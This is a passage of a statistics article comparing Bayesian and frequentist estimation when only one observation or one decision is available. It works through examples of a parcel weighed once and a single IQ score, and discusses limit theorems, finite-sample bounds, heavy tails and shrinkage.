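# Bayesian and frequentist estimation from a single observation, and why large-sample guarantees fail for one-shot decisions

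## Two ways to estimate an unknown quantity

Statistical estimation uses data to judge the value of a quantity that nobody can observe exactly, such as the weight of a parcel, the average income in a city, or the share of patients whom a drug would help. Statisticians have two general methods. Frequentists treat the quantity as a fixed number and judge a method of guessing by its errors over many repetitions. Bayesians put a probability distribution on the quantity and revise it when data come in. The Bayesian formula goes back to Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price found among his late friend's papers and sent to the Royal Society in 1763. *Bayesians vs. frequentists* (LaValle, 2020) reports that Bayesian analysis tended to dominate the literature for most of the nineteenth century. Frequentist ideas became more popular in the twentieth,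 as the more rigorous interpretation of probability, and Bayesian methods have since regained credibility.

Textbooks often defend both methods on the grounds that, with plentiful data, estimates settle on the truth and people who began with different opinions come to agree. Those defences are of little use to someone who has a single measurement, or who will act on it only once. For that person, details that can be ignored in large samples matter a good deal, beginning with what each method averages over.

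### A parcel weighed once

Suppose a clerk weighs a parcel once, and the scale shows 103 grams. The parameter, written θ, is the parcel's true weight, a fixed number that the clerk does not know. From the manufacturer's tests, the clerk knows that the scale's readings follow a bell-shaped normal distribution centred on the true weight, with a standard deviation of 2 grams. About two readings in three therefore fall within 2 grams of the true weight, and 95 in 100 fall within about 3.9 grams.

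That description of the scale is the model. For each weight the parcel might have, it gives the probability of every reading the scale might show. The reading is the observation. Statisticians write X for the reading before it is taken and x for the number that appears, here 103. The number of observations is n, so here n = 1. The figure of 2 grams could not have come from the reading, because a single reading has no scatter to measure.

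With the reading fixed at 103, the height of the model's curve at that reading is a function of θ, called the likelihood. It peaks at θ = 103, falls to about 61% of its peak at 105 grams, and to about 1% at 109 grams. The likelihood ranks weights by how well they would account for the reading, not by how probable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) illustrates the difference with a story adapted from the statistician R. A. Fisher. A woman claims to know by taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she is right about five cups out of five. An accuracy of 100% makes this record most likely, yet hardly anyone would believe that she will never make a mistake.

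An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the parameter. One estimator is "report the reading". Another is "answer 100 grams, whatever the scale shows", which is not absurd if the sender's label reads 100 grams. To compare them, the clerk needs a loss function, which puts a number on the harm done by guessing a when the truth is θ. A common choice is squared error, (a − θ)², which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. Mathematics does not determine which loss function to use. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, makes the same point about "success" in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), where he calls its definition a subjective matter that lies outside mathematics.

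The clerk cannot compute the loss of any actual guess, because θ is unknown, but can compute an average loss. Frequentists and Bayesians take this average differently. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a teaching notebook adapted from work by the statistician Philip Stark, frequentists hold the parameter constant and consider repeated measurement, while Bayesians hold the measurement constant and consider repeated draws of the parameter from the prior.

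### The frequentist method

A frequentist keeps the parcel's weight fixed and averages the loss over all the readings the scale might have shown. The result is the risk of the rule. For a rule δ, LaValle gives it, in slightly different symbols, as

R(θ, δ) = ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) p(x | θ) dx

where L is the loss, δ(x) is the guess that the rule produces from the reading x, and p(x | θ) is the density of that reading when the true weight is θ. With squared error, "report the reading" has a risk of 4, the square of the standard deviation, whatever the parcel weighs. "Answer 100 grams" has a risk of (θ − 100)². That is zero for a parcel of exactly 100 grams, below 4 for any parcel within 2 grams of it, and 400 for a parcel of 120 grams.

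So the better rule depends on θ, which the clerk is trying to estimate. As LaValle notes, one rule rarely has the lowest risk at every value of the parameter, and comparing risks usually eliminates some rules without identifying a single best one. Frequentists therefore add requirements. They may insist on an unbiased estimator, one whose average over repeated data equals θ, or look for the minimax rule, whose worst risk over all values of θ is as small as possible. Of the clerk's two rules, only "report the reading" has bounded risk.

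Once the clerk knows how the scale errs, he can calculate the risk without a second weighing, because the repetitions are imaginary and come from the model. This is as true at n = 1 as at n = 1,000. The calculation does require θ to be fixed, and Neyman held strictly to this in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He did not know the thousandth decimal of π, but he refused to call it random, since no experiment decides it. He treated the average income of London's permanent residents in 1935 in the same way. In his theory, the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 is either zero or one, and the only way to learn which is to find out the actual average. He acknowledged that Harold Jeffreys, who had communicated the paper for publication, held a different theory, in which earlier economic knowledge could give the same statement a probability of, say, a half.

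Two meanings of "probability" underlie this disagreement. The physical meaning is the frequency or tendency with which something happens, while the epistemic meaning is a degree of belief or support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the physical meaning with frequentist statistics and the epistemic one with Bayesian statistics, though it adds that the match is not exact.

### The Bayesian method

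A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability distribution for θ that describes what the clerk thinks about the parcel's weight before looking at the display. It may rest on the label, or on the weights of past parcels from the same sender. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the likelihood:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

On the right, p(θ) is the prior and p(x | θ) is the likelihood. The denominator p(x) is the sum of their product over all values of θ, or the integral if θ is continuous. The left side is the posterior, the distribution for θ given the reading. It equals the prior multiplied by the likelihood at each value of θ, rescaled so that the total is one.

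The encyclopedia's tea-taster example allows just two hypotheses, that she is guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, or that she has some skill, with a 3/4 chance. The prior probabilities are 2/3 for guessing and 1/3 for skill. Five correct answers have probability 32/1,024 if she is guessing and 243/1,024 if she is skilled. Multiplying each by its prior gives a ratio of 64 to 243, so the posterior probability of skill is 243/307, or about 79%. For a parcel's weight, the same multiplication applies at every point of a continuous range, and a single reading is enough to carry it out. If the clerk weighs the parcel again, the posterior from the first reading becomes the prior for the second.

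To choose an estimate from the posterior, a Bayesian averages the loss of each possible guess over the posterior and takes the guess with the smallest average loss. Under squared error, this is the posterior mean. If guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high, the best guess increases.

Most priors are proper, meaning that their total is 1. Some Bayesians also use improper priors, such as a uniform spread over the whole number line. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, although the resulting posterior may be one.

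In his 1937 *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman calls Bayes' theorem a theoretically perfect solution when the parameter is a random variable with a known distribution. He thought such cases were rare for two reasons: parameters are generally constants, and even when they vary at random, their distribution is usually unknown. A Bayesian who takes probability as degree of belief rejects the first reason and answers the second by stating a prior.

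### Confidence and credible intervals

A single guess gives no idea of its own accuracy, so both schools also report intervals. They look alike on the page.

A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the parameter's true value in at least a stated share of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The actual share is the procedure's coverage. The clerk could take the reading and extend the interval 3.9 grams on either side. Since 95% of readings fall within 3.9 grams of the true value, whatever it is, 95% of intervals made this way contain it. This time the interval runs from 99.1 to 106.9 grams.

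The 95% is a property of the procedure. Before the weighing, the endpoints are random and the statement "the interval will contain θ" has a probability, but afterwards nothing is random. Neyman warned readers against replacing X in the formula with the observed x, because this produces nonsense such as "the probability that 5 lies between 1 and 3 is 0.95", when that probability is zero.

A credible interval contains a stated share of the posterior probability. If 95% of the clerk's posterior lies between two weights, then given the reading, the model and the prior, the clerk assigns a 95% probability to the parcel's weight being between them. Unlike a confidence level, this probability is about the particular parcel on the scale. But it depends on the prior, so a colleague with a different prior will get a different interval from the same reading.

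The two methods sometimes give the same interval. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, point out that for the standard normal model, frequentist confidence intervals are identical to the credible intervals from the customary "objective" prior. For the parcel, that is the improper uniform prior. The clerk would get 99.1 to 106.9 grams with either method, but the interval would have a different meaning in each case.

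In other problems, an interval's credible probability differs from its coverage. Bayarri and Berger consider a slightly modified 95% credible interval for a success rate estimated from 50 trials. Its coverage ranges from 88.4% to 100% depending on the true rate. A confidence interval must have at least its stated coverage for every value of the parameter, so by that definition this is an 88.4% interval, even though its coverage averaged over neighbouring rates stays close to 95%.

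The example also shows that one can compute the coverage of any interval, regardless of how it was produced. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, discusses the statistician Donald Rubin's remark that Bayesian statistics is a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics is one for evaluating them, so a person can use both. But Gelman acknowledges that some inferences, such as those based on the minimax idea, are frequentist from the start.

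### Many observations and many decisions

A statistician may have many observations behind one estimate, or may use the same rule on many separate problems. If the clerk weighed the same parcel a hundred times, the mean would have a standard deviation of 0.2 grams instead of 2, provided the errors were independent. A post office that weighs every parcel once has n = 1 for each of them, however many thousand it handles in a month. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, distinguishes these counts by writing n for the sample size and N for the number of separate problems to which people apply a procedure.

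Neyman gives two examples that differ in whether there are many observations or many quantities to estimate. In one, a government surveys a sample of farms to estimate a single figure about all the farms in its territory on a certain date. It can have plenty of observations, but it has only one quantity to estimate. In the other, a clinic measures blood sugar in thousands of patients, but may run only a few parallel analyses for each. An insurer with good mortality tables and many policies has both many observations and many quantities to estimate. A person who weighs one parcel once, to make one decision, has only one of each.

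The uses of a procedure need not resemble each other. Neyman imagined a statistician who handles a thousand different estimation problems, each with its own parameter and model, and constructs a 99% confidence interval for each. About 99% of the intervals will contain their parameters. Berger derives this from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials tends to settle near its expected value, and regards such real, repeated use as the gold standard for frequentist evaluation. Textbooks more often describe endless repetitions of one experiment with one fixed θ. Bayarri and Berger call that solely a thought experiment, since nobody keeps repeating the same problem in practice. These imagined repetitions define risk and coverage, but they don't give the clerk any more readings or decisions to make.

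Having few observations limits what a person knows about the parameter. The estimate is rough, the prior has more influence on the posterior, and the data offer little check on the model. More readings, or a better scale, would help. Having few decisions is a separate problem, which can arise even when the parameter is known perfectly. Suppose someone has watched a bent coin land heads in 60% of a million tosses and must now bet once. They have almost nothing left to estimate, but the bet will still either win or lose, and there will be no later bets to bring their average result closer to the expected value.

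The post office, by contrast, never knows the weight of any parcel to better than a couple of grams, but over ten thousand parcels with independent errors the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.02 grams, so its total charges are nearly right. This holds only if the scale is right on average. If it reads 3 grams heavy, the average error stays close to 3 grams however many parcels are weighed.

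Both methods still apply when the clerk has one reading and one decision to make, because the risk of a rule and the posterior for θ are both well defined at n = 1. But the risk averages the loss over possible readings, and the posterior expected loss averages it over possible weights, while the clerk has only one reading and the parcel only one weight. Why the clerk should use either average to make a single decision is a separate question from how accurately one reading determines the weight.

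## What the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem say about one observation

Much of the trust that people place in statistical averages rests on the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. Both are asymptotic results, meaning that they describe how the average of the data behaves as the sample size n grows without limit. Other theorems apply to finite samples, but at n = 1 the margins they give are very wide or useless.

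### The two limit theorems

Let X₁, X₂, ... be independent observations from one distribution with a finite mean μ, and let X̄ₙ be the average of the first n. By the law of large numbers, the probability that X̄ₙ differs from μ by more than any fixed positive amount tends to zero as n increases. If the variance σ² is also finite, the central limit theorem applies to the remaining error. As n grows, the distribution of √n(X̄ₙ − μ)/σ approaches the standard normal, whatever the shape of the original distribution. The textbook 95% interval, which extends 1.96σ/√n on either side of the average, comes from this theorem.

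With one observation, the average is the observation, so it has whatever distribution a single observation has. The clerk's margin of 3.9 grams is also 1.96 standard deviations, but the clerk got the normal curve from the manufacturer's tests. Had the errors followed some other curve, the central limit theorem would have done nothing to correct the interval. (The law of large numbers also serves as a defence of acting on expected values, but there the number that grows is the number of decisions.)

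A limit places no constraint on any particular n, because two sequences can differ for their first ten billion terms and agree from then on. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who called limit theorems "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer's example is an estimator that equals 42 whenever n is below ten billion, and from then on equals the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value at which the likelihood peaks. This estimator has the same asymptotic properties as maximum likelihood. Similarly, the average of the clerk's readings converges to the true weight, but so does an estimator that answers "42 grams" until there are ten billion readings and then switches to the average, so convergence alone gives no reason to prefer the average.

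Geyer argues that the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal when the log-likelihood is close to a parabola with a fixed curvature, regardless of the sample size. The parcel example meets this condition at n = 1. Its log-likelihood is −(103 − θ)²/8 plus a constant, which is an exact parabola, so the estimate is exactly normal. A large sample, however, does not guarantee a good approximation. In a genetic model of related individuals, Geyer found that the usual approximation needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals but not with 2,000.

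As the practical check, he recommends simulating many data sets from the fitted model and seeing how the estimator behaves. This is possible at n = 1 because the simulation's accuracy depends on computing time, not sample size. But the method assumes that the model's form is correct, and a single observation provides little evidence about whether it is.

### Guarantees at a fixed n

Chebyshev's inequality is the simplest finite-sample guarantee for an average. It requires the distribution to have a finite variance but not any particular shape. The average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. If the average fell at least t away from μ with probability p, those deviations alone would contribute at least pt² to its variance, so p cannot exceed σ²/(nt²). This bound equals 5% when t = σ√(20/n).

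At n = 1 this margin is 4.47σ. For the parcel it is 8.9 grams, which gives an interval from 94.1 to 111.9 grams, more than twice as wide as the one from the normal model. The clerk would have to weigh the parcel six times to bring Chebyshev's margin below the 3.9 grams that the normal model gives after one weighing.

Chebyshev's inequality leaves little room for a narrower margin. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that for every n some distribution makes the average miss nearly as often as the inequality allows. At n = 1, his lower bound equals Chebyshev's upper bound. For example, a scale might read 8.94 grams too high or too low 5% of the time, with equal chances, and be exactly right otherwise. Its errors would have a standard deviation of 2 grams, the same as the clerk's scale. Someone who knows only the standard deviation therefore cannot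 safely claim a margin smaller than 8.94 grams around the reading.

Chebyshev's margin also requires a value for σ, which one observation cannot supply. Hoeffding's inequality replaces σ with known limits on the data. Suppose doctors want to know what share of patients a drug would help, and score each treated patient 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, give the inequality for data of this kind, and the same formula applies to any observations between 0 and 1. Except with probability δ, the average lies within

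√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true mean. For 95% confidence this comes to 1.36/√n.

After one patient, the margin is 1.36. Recovery rates range only from 0 to 1, so the interval contains every possible rate. It is certain to include the true rate, but the doctors learn nothing from it. If two patients both fail to recover, the interval excludes rates above 96%. If exactly half the patients recover, the interval excludes no rates until there are eight patients. A margin of 0.1 requires 185 patients, and a margin of 0.05 requires 738, because halving the margin takes four times the data.

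One patient's result can be informative even when Hoeffding's inequality gives an uninformative interval at n = 1, because the inequality has to hold for every distribution on values between 0 and 1. When the family of distributions is known, exact calculations can give informative intervals from one observation.

### The distance from the normal curve

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error of the normal approximation at a given n, provided the observations have a finite third absolute moment. Let β be the expected value of |X − μ|³/σ³, which is never less than 1 and is large for lopsided or heavy-tailed distributions. For every x, the probability that the standardized average is at most x differs from the normal probability by at most Cβ/√n, where C is the same for all distributions. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, a history of the problem, traces the best proven upper bound on C from 0.82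 in 1967 to 0.4690 in 2013. Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be below 0.4097.

A fair coin has β = 1, so at n = 1 the bound is 0.47. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, tails lies one standard deviation below the mean. The normal curve gives a result that low or lower a probability of 16%, but the coin lands tails 50% of the time, so the true distance is 0.34. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) cites a proof by Lutz Mattner that the constant falls to 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, for symmetric coin tosses. Even with that constant, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 1,600 tosses.

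The bound is much looser for rare outcomes. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, β is 9.85 and the bound at n = 1 is 4.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound drops below 1 only at 22 patients and reaches 0.05 at about 8,500.

In work on the best constant, "sufficiently large" can mean an enormous n. Mathematicians conjecture that 0.4097 is enough for every distribution and every n. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved this for all n above about 2·exp(10¹⁷), a number with more than 43 quadrillion digits. They did not try to find the smallest threshold that would work, and they left the conjecture open for smaller n in general. For n = 1, however, Bentkus and Kirša had already proved a sharp and stronger bound, 0.3704β, without using asymptotic theory. For the fair coin this gives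 0.37, close to the true value of 0.34, which confirms that a single toss is far from normal.

### Data that average out slowly, or never

Averaging more observations does not always help. The Cauchy distribution is a symmetric bell-shaped curve, the distribution of the ratio of two independent standard normal variables. Because its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, neither limit theorem applies. The average of n Cauchy observations has the same distribution as one observation.

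The proof uses the characteristic function, a transform that turns sums of independent variables into products. For a standard Cauchy variable it is e^(−|t|). Dividing the variable by n changes this to e^(−|t|/n), and multiplying n such terms gives e^(−|t|) again, so the average of n observations has the same distribution as a single observation. About 95% of single observations fall within 12.7 units of the centre, and so do about 95% of averages of a million observations. The median, however, does converge to the centre, and with a hundred observations it usually lies within about 0.3 of it.

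Some distributions between the normal and the Cauchy have a finite mean, but their averages approach it very slowly. For many heavy-tailed quantities, the chance of a value beyond x falls roughly as x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. The mean is finite if α exceeds 1, and the variance is finite if α exceeds 2. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compares such distributions by the mean absolute error of the average. His benchmark is the family of stable distributions, in which a sum of independent copies has the same shape as a single copy. The Cauchy is the symmetric member with α = 1, and the normal is the member with α = 2. For α above 1, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), which is 1/√n for the normal but only n^(−1/3) at α = 3/2.

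The table shows how this affects sample sizes. The middle column follows from the formula, and the right-hand column, for symmetric stable distributions, comes from Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

| Tail exponent α | Increase in n needed to halve the error | Observations needed to match 30 normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 4 times | 30 |
| 7/4 | 5 times | 75 |
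| 3/2 | 8 times | 567 |
| 5/4 | 32 times | 574,634 |
| 9/8 | 512 times | 6 trillion |
| 1 (Cauchy) | never | never |

An "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, has an exponent α of about 1.14. For this distribution, the book gives the required sample size as 10¹¹ observations, and the 2018 article gives it as more than 10⁹ times the number needed for a normal distribution. When α is this close to 1, the results are extremely sensitive to its exact value and to how one equates the spread of two unlike distributions. Neither figure should therefore be taken literally, but both are far larger than any sample an economist could collect.

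Taleb's figures for milder cases are too high. He writes that Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with tail exponent α = 3, needs 120 observations to get the same drop in variance as 30 normal ones, and that a one-sided Pareto distribution with the same exponent needs 543. Both distributions have finite variance, so averaging n observations divides the variance by n, just as it does for the normal distribution. Even if mean absolute error is used instead, the convergence rates in his own tables imply roughly 45 and 65 observations. The drastic slowdown occurs in distributions with α below 2.

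A person with one observation cannot tell which row of the table applies. Heavy-tailed distributions produce mostly unremarkable values, so a reading of 103 grams is no evidence that the scale never makes huge errors. An extreme reading supports a much safer inference. If the parcel's label read 100 grams and the scale showed 150, the reading would be 25 standard deviations from the label, and the clerk should conclude that the label or the normal model is wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues more generally that an observer can rule out thin tails but can never confirm them from data alone.

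### Whether a better rule than the average would help

Chebyshev's margin is nearly the best possible for the average, but another estimator might do better under the same weak assumptions. Catoni proved that no estimator can guarantee a 95% margin below 1.96σ/√n if the data could be normal with standard deviation σ. At n = 1, the best attainable margin for all distributions with that standard deviation is therefore between 1.96σ and 4.47σ.

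For larger samples, Catoni found an estimator that comes close to the floor. The ordinary average is the value y at which the deviations Xᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni's estimator applies a function to each deviation before summing. The function leaves small deviations nearly unchanged and shrinks large ones, so a single extreme observation cannot move the estimate far. With n = 100, the estimator's guaranteed 95% margin is 0.28σ, compared with 0.45σ from Chebyshev's inequality and a floor of 0.20σ.

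The guarantee requires n to exceed 2 ln(1/ε), where ε is the chance of missing on each side. For a 95% interval, ε is 0.025, so the guarantee begins at eight observations. At eight, its margin is 3.4σ, wider than Chebyshev's 1.6σ, and it becomes the narrower of the two only at twelve. At n = 1, there are no other observations to damp a deviation, so the estimator returns the reading itself.

The median of means is another way to limit the influence of wild observations. The statistician divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of those averages. Devroye and colleagues prove that for any distribution with a finite variance, its error exceeds

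7.69σ √((1 + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at most δ, provided δ is at least e^(1 − n/2). At 95% confidence, that again means at least eight observations. The large constant makes this guarantee weaker than Chebyshev's until the required confidence passes about 99.8%. Beyond that point the advantage grows quickly. If the chance of a miss must be one in a million, Chebyshev's margin is 1,000σ/√n and the median of means needs only about 30σ/√n, but the user must have at least 30 observations.

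Both methods also require the confidence level to be chosen in advance. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that the median of means depends on this level, and that Catoni's estimator depends on both the level and the variance. Devroye and colleagues show that this dependence is partly unavoidable. If the variance is finite but otherwise unknown, no single estimator achieves a margin of this form, with a fixed constant, across a range of confidence levels. They also prove that even an estimator designed for one level cannot achieve it once δ is smaller than roughly e^(−5L²n), where L is the constant in front of σ. The number of observations therefore limits the confidence level at which any estimator can achieve such a margin.

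Two hypothetical contracts illustrate the reason. Each pays nothing with probability 99%. Otherwise, one pays £1 million and the other costs £1 million, so their expected values are £10,000 and −£10,000. Under either contract, a single observation will be zero 99% of the time. When it is, any estimator must return the same guess for both contracts, and that guess cannot be right for both. Even after 69 observations, the chance of having seen only zeros is about 50%.

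Devroye and colleagues use pairs of distributions like these to show that when the variance may be infinite and only the average size of |X − μ|^1.5 is known, no estimator's guaranteed margin can shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The average's margin shrinks at the same rate at α = 3/2, so the slow progress in the table is not just due to averaging.

Stronger assumptions can improve an estimate of the mean. For Pareto data, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends estimating the tail exponent first and calculating the mean from it. This is more accurate than the sample average because the exponent accounts for rare, enormous values that have not yet appeared. But this method assumes that the tail continues to follow the Pareto formula beyond the data, and if the tail does not, the estimate can be badly wrong.

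### Limit theorems for Bayesians

Bayesians often answer complaints about subjective priors by pointing out that the data eventually outweigh the prior. Two theorems support this, and both describe what happens as the sample size n tends to infinity.

The first, by Joseph Doob, is about consistency. If θ is drawn from the prior and observations accumulate without end, then under mild conditions the posterior concentrates on the true θ with probability one. The exceptions form a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability zero. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay on an online forum, stresses how much this set can contain. Doob's theorem holds even for a clerk who is certain that the parcel weighs exactly 100 grams, because every other weight belongs to the exceptional set. With finitely many parameters, a prior that spreads some probability around every possible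 value usually avoids this problem. When the unknown is something like a whole curve, the exceptional set can be large, and Persi Diaconis and David Freedman constructed reasonable-looking priors whose posteriors fail to converge on the truth.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a more precise result for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, when the model is correct and the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a spread that does not depend on the prior. People with different priors then report nearly the same 95% credible intervals, and the coverage of these intervals approaches 95%. If the model is wrong, coverage can differ from 95% even in the limit, as noted in the forum essay.

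Neither theorem constrains the posterior after one observation. For any n, one can easily find a prior that meets all the conditions and still overwhelms the data. Suppose a clerk's prior for the parcel's weight is normal, with a mean of 100 grams and a standard deviation of 0.1 grams. It gives positive density to every weight, so the theorem applies. But a reading of 103 grams moves the posterior mean by less than a hundredth of a gram, and the data would count as much as the prior only after 400 readings. This prior is the Bayesian counterpart of Geyer's estimator that keeps returning 42.

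The tea taster example shows the same thing with two judges. Each correct answer is 1.5 times as likely if she is skilled as if she is guessing, so it multiplies any judge's odds that she is skilled by 1.5. One judge starts with a probability of 1/3 that she is skilled, and the other starts with 1/100. After one correct cup, their probabilities are 43% and 1.5%, which are still far apart. The claim that the prior washes out holds only after many cups. After thirty correct ones, both probabilities are above 99.9%.

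A prior can have little effect even at n = 1, but for a different reason. If the clerk's prior had a standard deviation of 50 grams, a reading of 103 would leave the posterior mean within a hundredth of a gram of the reading. That prior is almost flat over the few grams where the likelihood is not negligible, so it barely affects the posterior. The clerk can verify this from the prior and the likelihood, without a large sample.

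## Updating a prior on one observation

With a moderately strong prior, the prior and the single reading both matter, and the Bayesian and frequentist answers can differ enough to change what someone does.

An intelligence test is a convenient example because publishers scale the scores to a population mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *Single Parameter Inference* works through a test whose error has a standard deviation of 10, taken by a man who scores 120. Suppose instead that someone scores 130 on this test. The parameter θ is this person's true score, the average they would get over endless sittings if practice and fatigue had no effect. A psychologist who knows nothing else about the person uses the population's distribution as the prior.

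### The normal update

Let the prior be normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the reading x be normal around θ with standard deviation σ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two densities, which adds their exponents:

−(θ − m)²/2τ² − (x − θ)²/2σ²

This is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal. In the exponent of a normal density with mean M and variance V, the coefficient of θ² is −1/2V and the coefficient of θ is M/V. Matching these to the sum above gives

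1/V = 1/τ² + 1/σ²

M = (1 − w)m + wx, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so the first line means that precisions add. For the test, the prior contributes 1/225 = 0.0044 and the reading 1/100 = 0.0100. Their sum, 0.0144, gives a posterior standard deviation of 8.3. The reading gets a weight w of 225/325, or 0.69, and the posterior mean is 100 + 0.69 × 30 = 120.8.

The estimate is lower than the observed score because a high score is more likely to be above the person's true score than below it. People with true scores of 120 and 140 are equally likely to score 130, since both require a 10-point error. But under this prior, true scores near 120 are about 14 times as common as true scores near 140.

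The 95% credible interval runs from 104.5 to 137.1, and the 95% confidence interval from 110.4 to 149.6. Only the confidence interval includes 145, so a school that wanted to know whether the person's true score might be that high would get a different answer from each. The credible interval is 17% narrower, and under this prior the confidence interval contains only 89% of the posterior probability.

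The posterior standard deviation does not depend on the reading. It would still be 8.3 after a score of 180, although under this model only about 5 people in a million would score that high. The width of the credible interval therefore cannot be used to detect a conflict between the prior and the reading.

### One reading and a hundred

With n independent readings, their average replaces x and σ²/n replaces σ². The weight on the data becomes n/(n + σ²/τ²). Here σ²/τ² is 0.44, so the prior counts as much as 0.44 of a reading, whatever n is. The table compares one reading of 130 with a hundred readings that average 130.

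| | One reading | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the data | 0.69 | 0.996 |
| Posterior mean | 120.8 | 129.9 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 95% credible interval | 104.5 to 137.1 | 127.9 to 131.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 110.4 to 149.6 | 128.0 to 132.0 |
| Change in the posterior mean if the prior mean rises by 1 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Posterior mean if the prior standard deviation is 7.5 instead of 15 | 110.8 | 129.5 |

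After a hundred readings the two methods nearly agree, as expected from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In this model, though, the formula gives the prior's exact influence for any number of readings. A one-point change in the prior mean moves the estimate by less than 0.05 only when there are at least nine readings.

At n = 1, a psychologist who reports only the posterior leaves readers unable to tell what came from the prior and what came from the test. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* recounts Le Cam's objection that the same distribution for a coin's chance of heads could be a posterior from a flat prior and 200 tosses, or someone's prior before any toss. Likewise, a normal distribution with mean 120.8 and standard deviation 8.3 could be an opinion someone held before the test. If the psychologist reports the prior and the reading separately, a reader with a different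 prior can redo the calculation. With a prior mean of 110, for instance, the posterior mean would be 123.8.

### When shrinking helps

Statisticians call the pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. Someone who doesn't accept the prior can still test whether shrinkage improves the estimator by comparing the mean squared error (the risk under squared-error loss) with and without shrinkage.

The raw reading has a mean squared error of 100 at every true score. The posterior mean varies less from one sitting to another, but it is biased towards 100. Its mean squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias:

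w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ − m)² = 47.9 + 0.095(θ − 100)²

This is below 100 when (θ − m)² is less than σ² + 2τ², which here is 550. Shrinking therefore helps if the true score is within about 23.5 points of the prior mean, from 76.5 to 123.5, and does harm beyond that. About 88% of the population falls inside this range. Shrinking helps most when the true score is exactly 100, where it lowers the error from 100 to 48, but the harm grows without limit as the true score moves away from the mean. For a true score of 160, shrinking raises the error from 100 to 389. Averaged over the whole population, it lowers the error from 100 to 69.

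The psychologist cannot tell from the reading whether this person is inside the range, because the confidence interval extends well above and below 123.5. A Bayesian would average over the posterior instead, which gives an expected squared error of 69 for the posterior mean and 154 for the raw reading. Both 100 and 154 are correct expected squared errors for the raw reading, but they average over different things. The figure of 100 averages over every score that one person might get, while 154 averages over everyone in the population who scores 130, most of whom scored above their true level.

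With a hundred readings, the choice of estimator hardly matters. Both have a mean squared error of about 1, and even at a true score of 145, shrinking the estimate raises that error by only 3%.

### Average coverage

Credible intervals also have a frequentist guarantee. If the true value is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from the model, a 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time. This holds exactly for every sample size, including a single observation.

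To see why, imagine a computer that draws a true score from the prior, draws a reading for that score, works out the credible interval, and repeats this many times. Sort the runs by reading. Among the runs with a reading of 130, the true scores follow the posterior for a reading of 130, so 95% of them lie in the interval from 104.5 to 137.1. The same argument applies to every other reading, so 95% of all runs are successes. Now sort the same runs by true score. The share of successes at each true score θ is the interval's coverage there, C(θ). Sorting does not change the total, so

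∫ C(θ) p(θ) dθ = 0.95

where p(θ) is the prior. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove this for particle physicists under the name "average coverage theorem". Their proof consists mainly of exchanging the order of a sum and an integral, and it uses no limit.

*Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, a post on Gelman's blog, describes how Cook, Gelman and Rubin used this result in 2006 to test Bayesian software. They drew true values from the prior, simulated data from those values, and ran the software on the data. If the software's 50% intervals do not contain the true values half the time, it has a bug.

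The guarantee holds even with no data. Before the test, the psychologist's 95% interval comes from the prior alone and runs from 70.6 to 129.4, which contains the true scores of 95% of the population. It always covers a person whose true score is 120 and never covers one whose true score is 135. The 95% is an average over people whose coverage is either 100% or zero, so no individual has a 95% chance of being covered. Observing one test score reduces these differences in coverage but doesn't remove them.

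With an improper prior, the meaning of average coverage is less clear, because nobody can draw a true value from the prior. Heinrich and colleagues define the average as a limit over wider and wider uniform priors. Very large true values dominate this limit, and they call the result "of academic rather than practical interest". In their simplest example, a physicist counts events once and calculates a 90% upper limit on the rate from a flat prior. Coverage is at least 90% at every rate, but its average is exactly 90% because coverage approaches 90% as the rate grows.

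### Coverage at one true score

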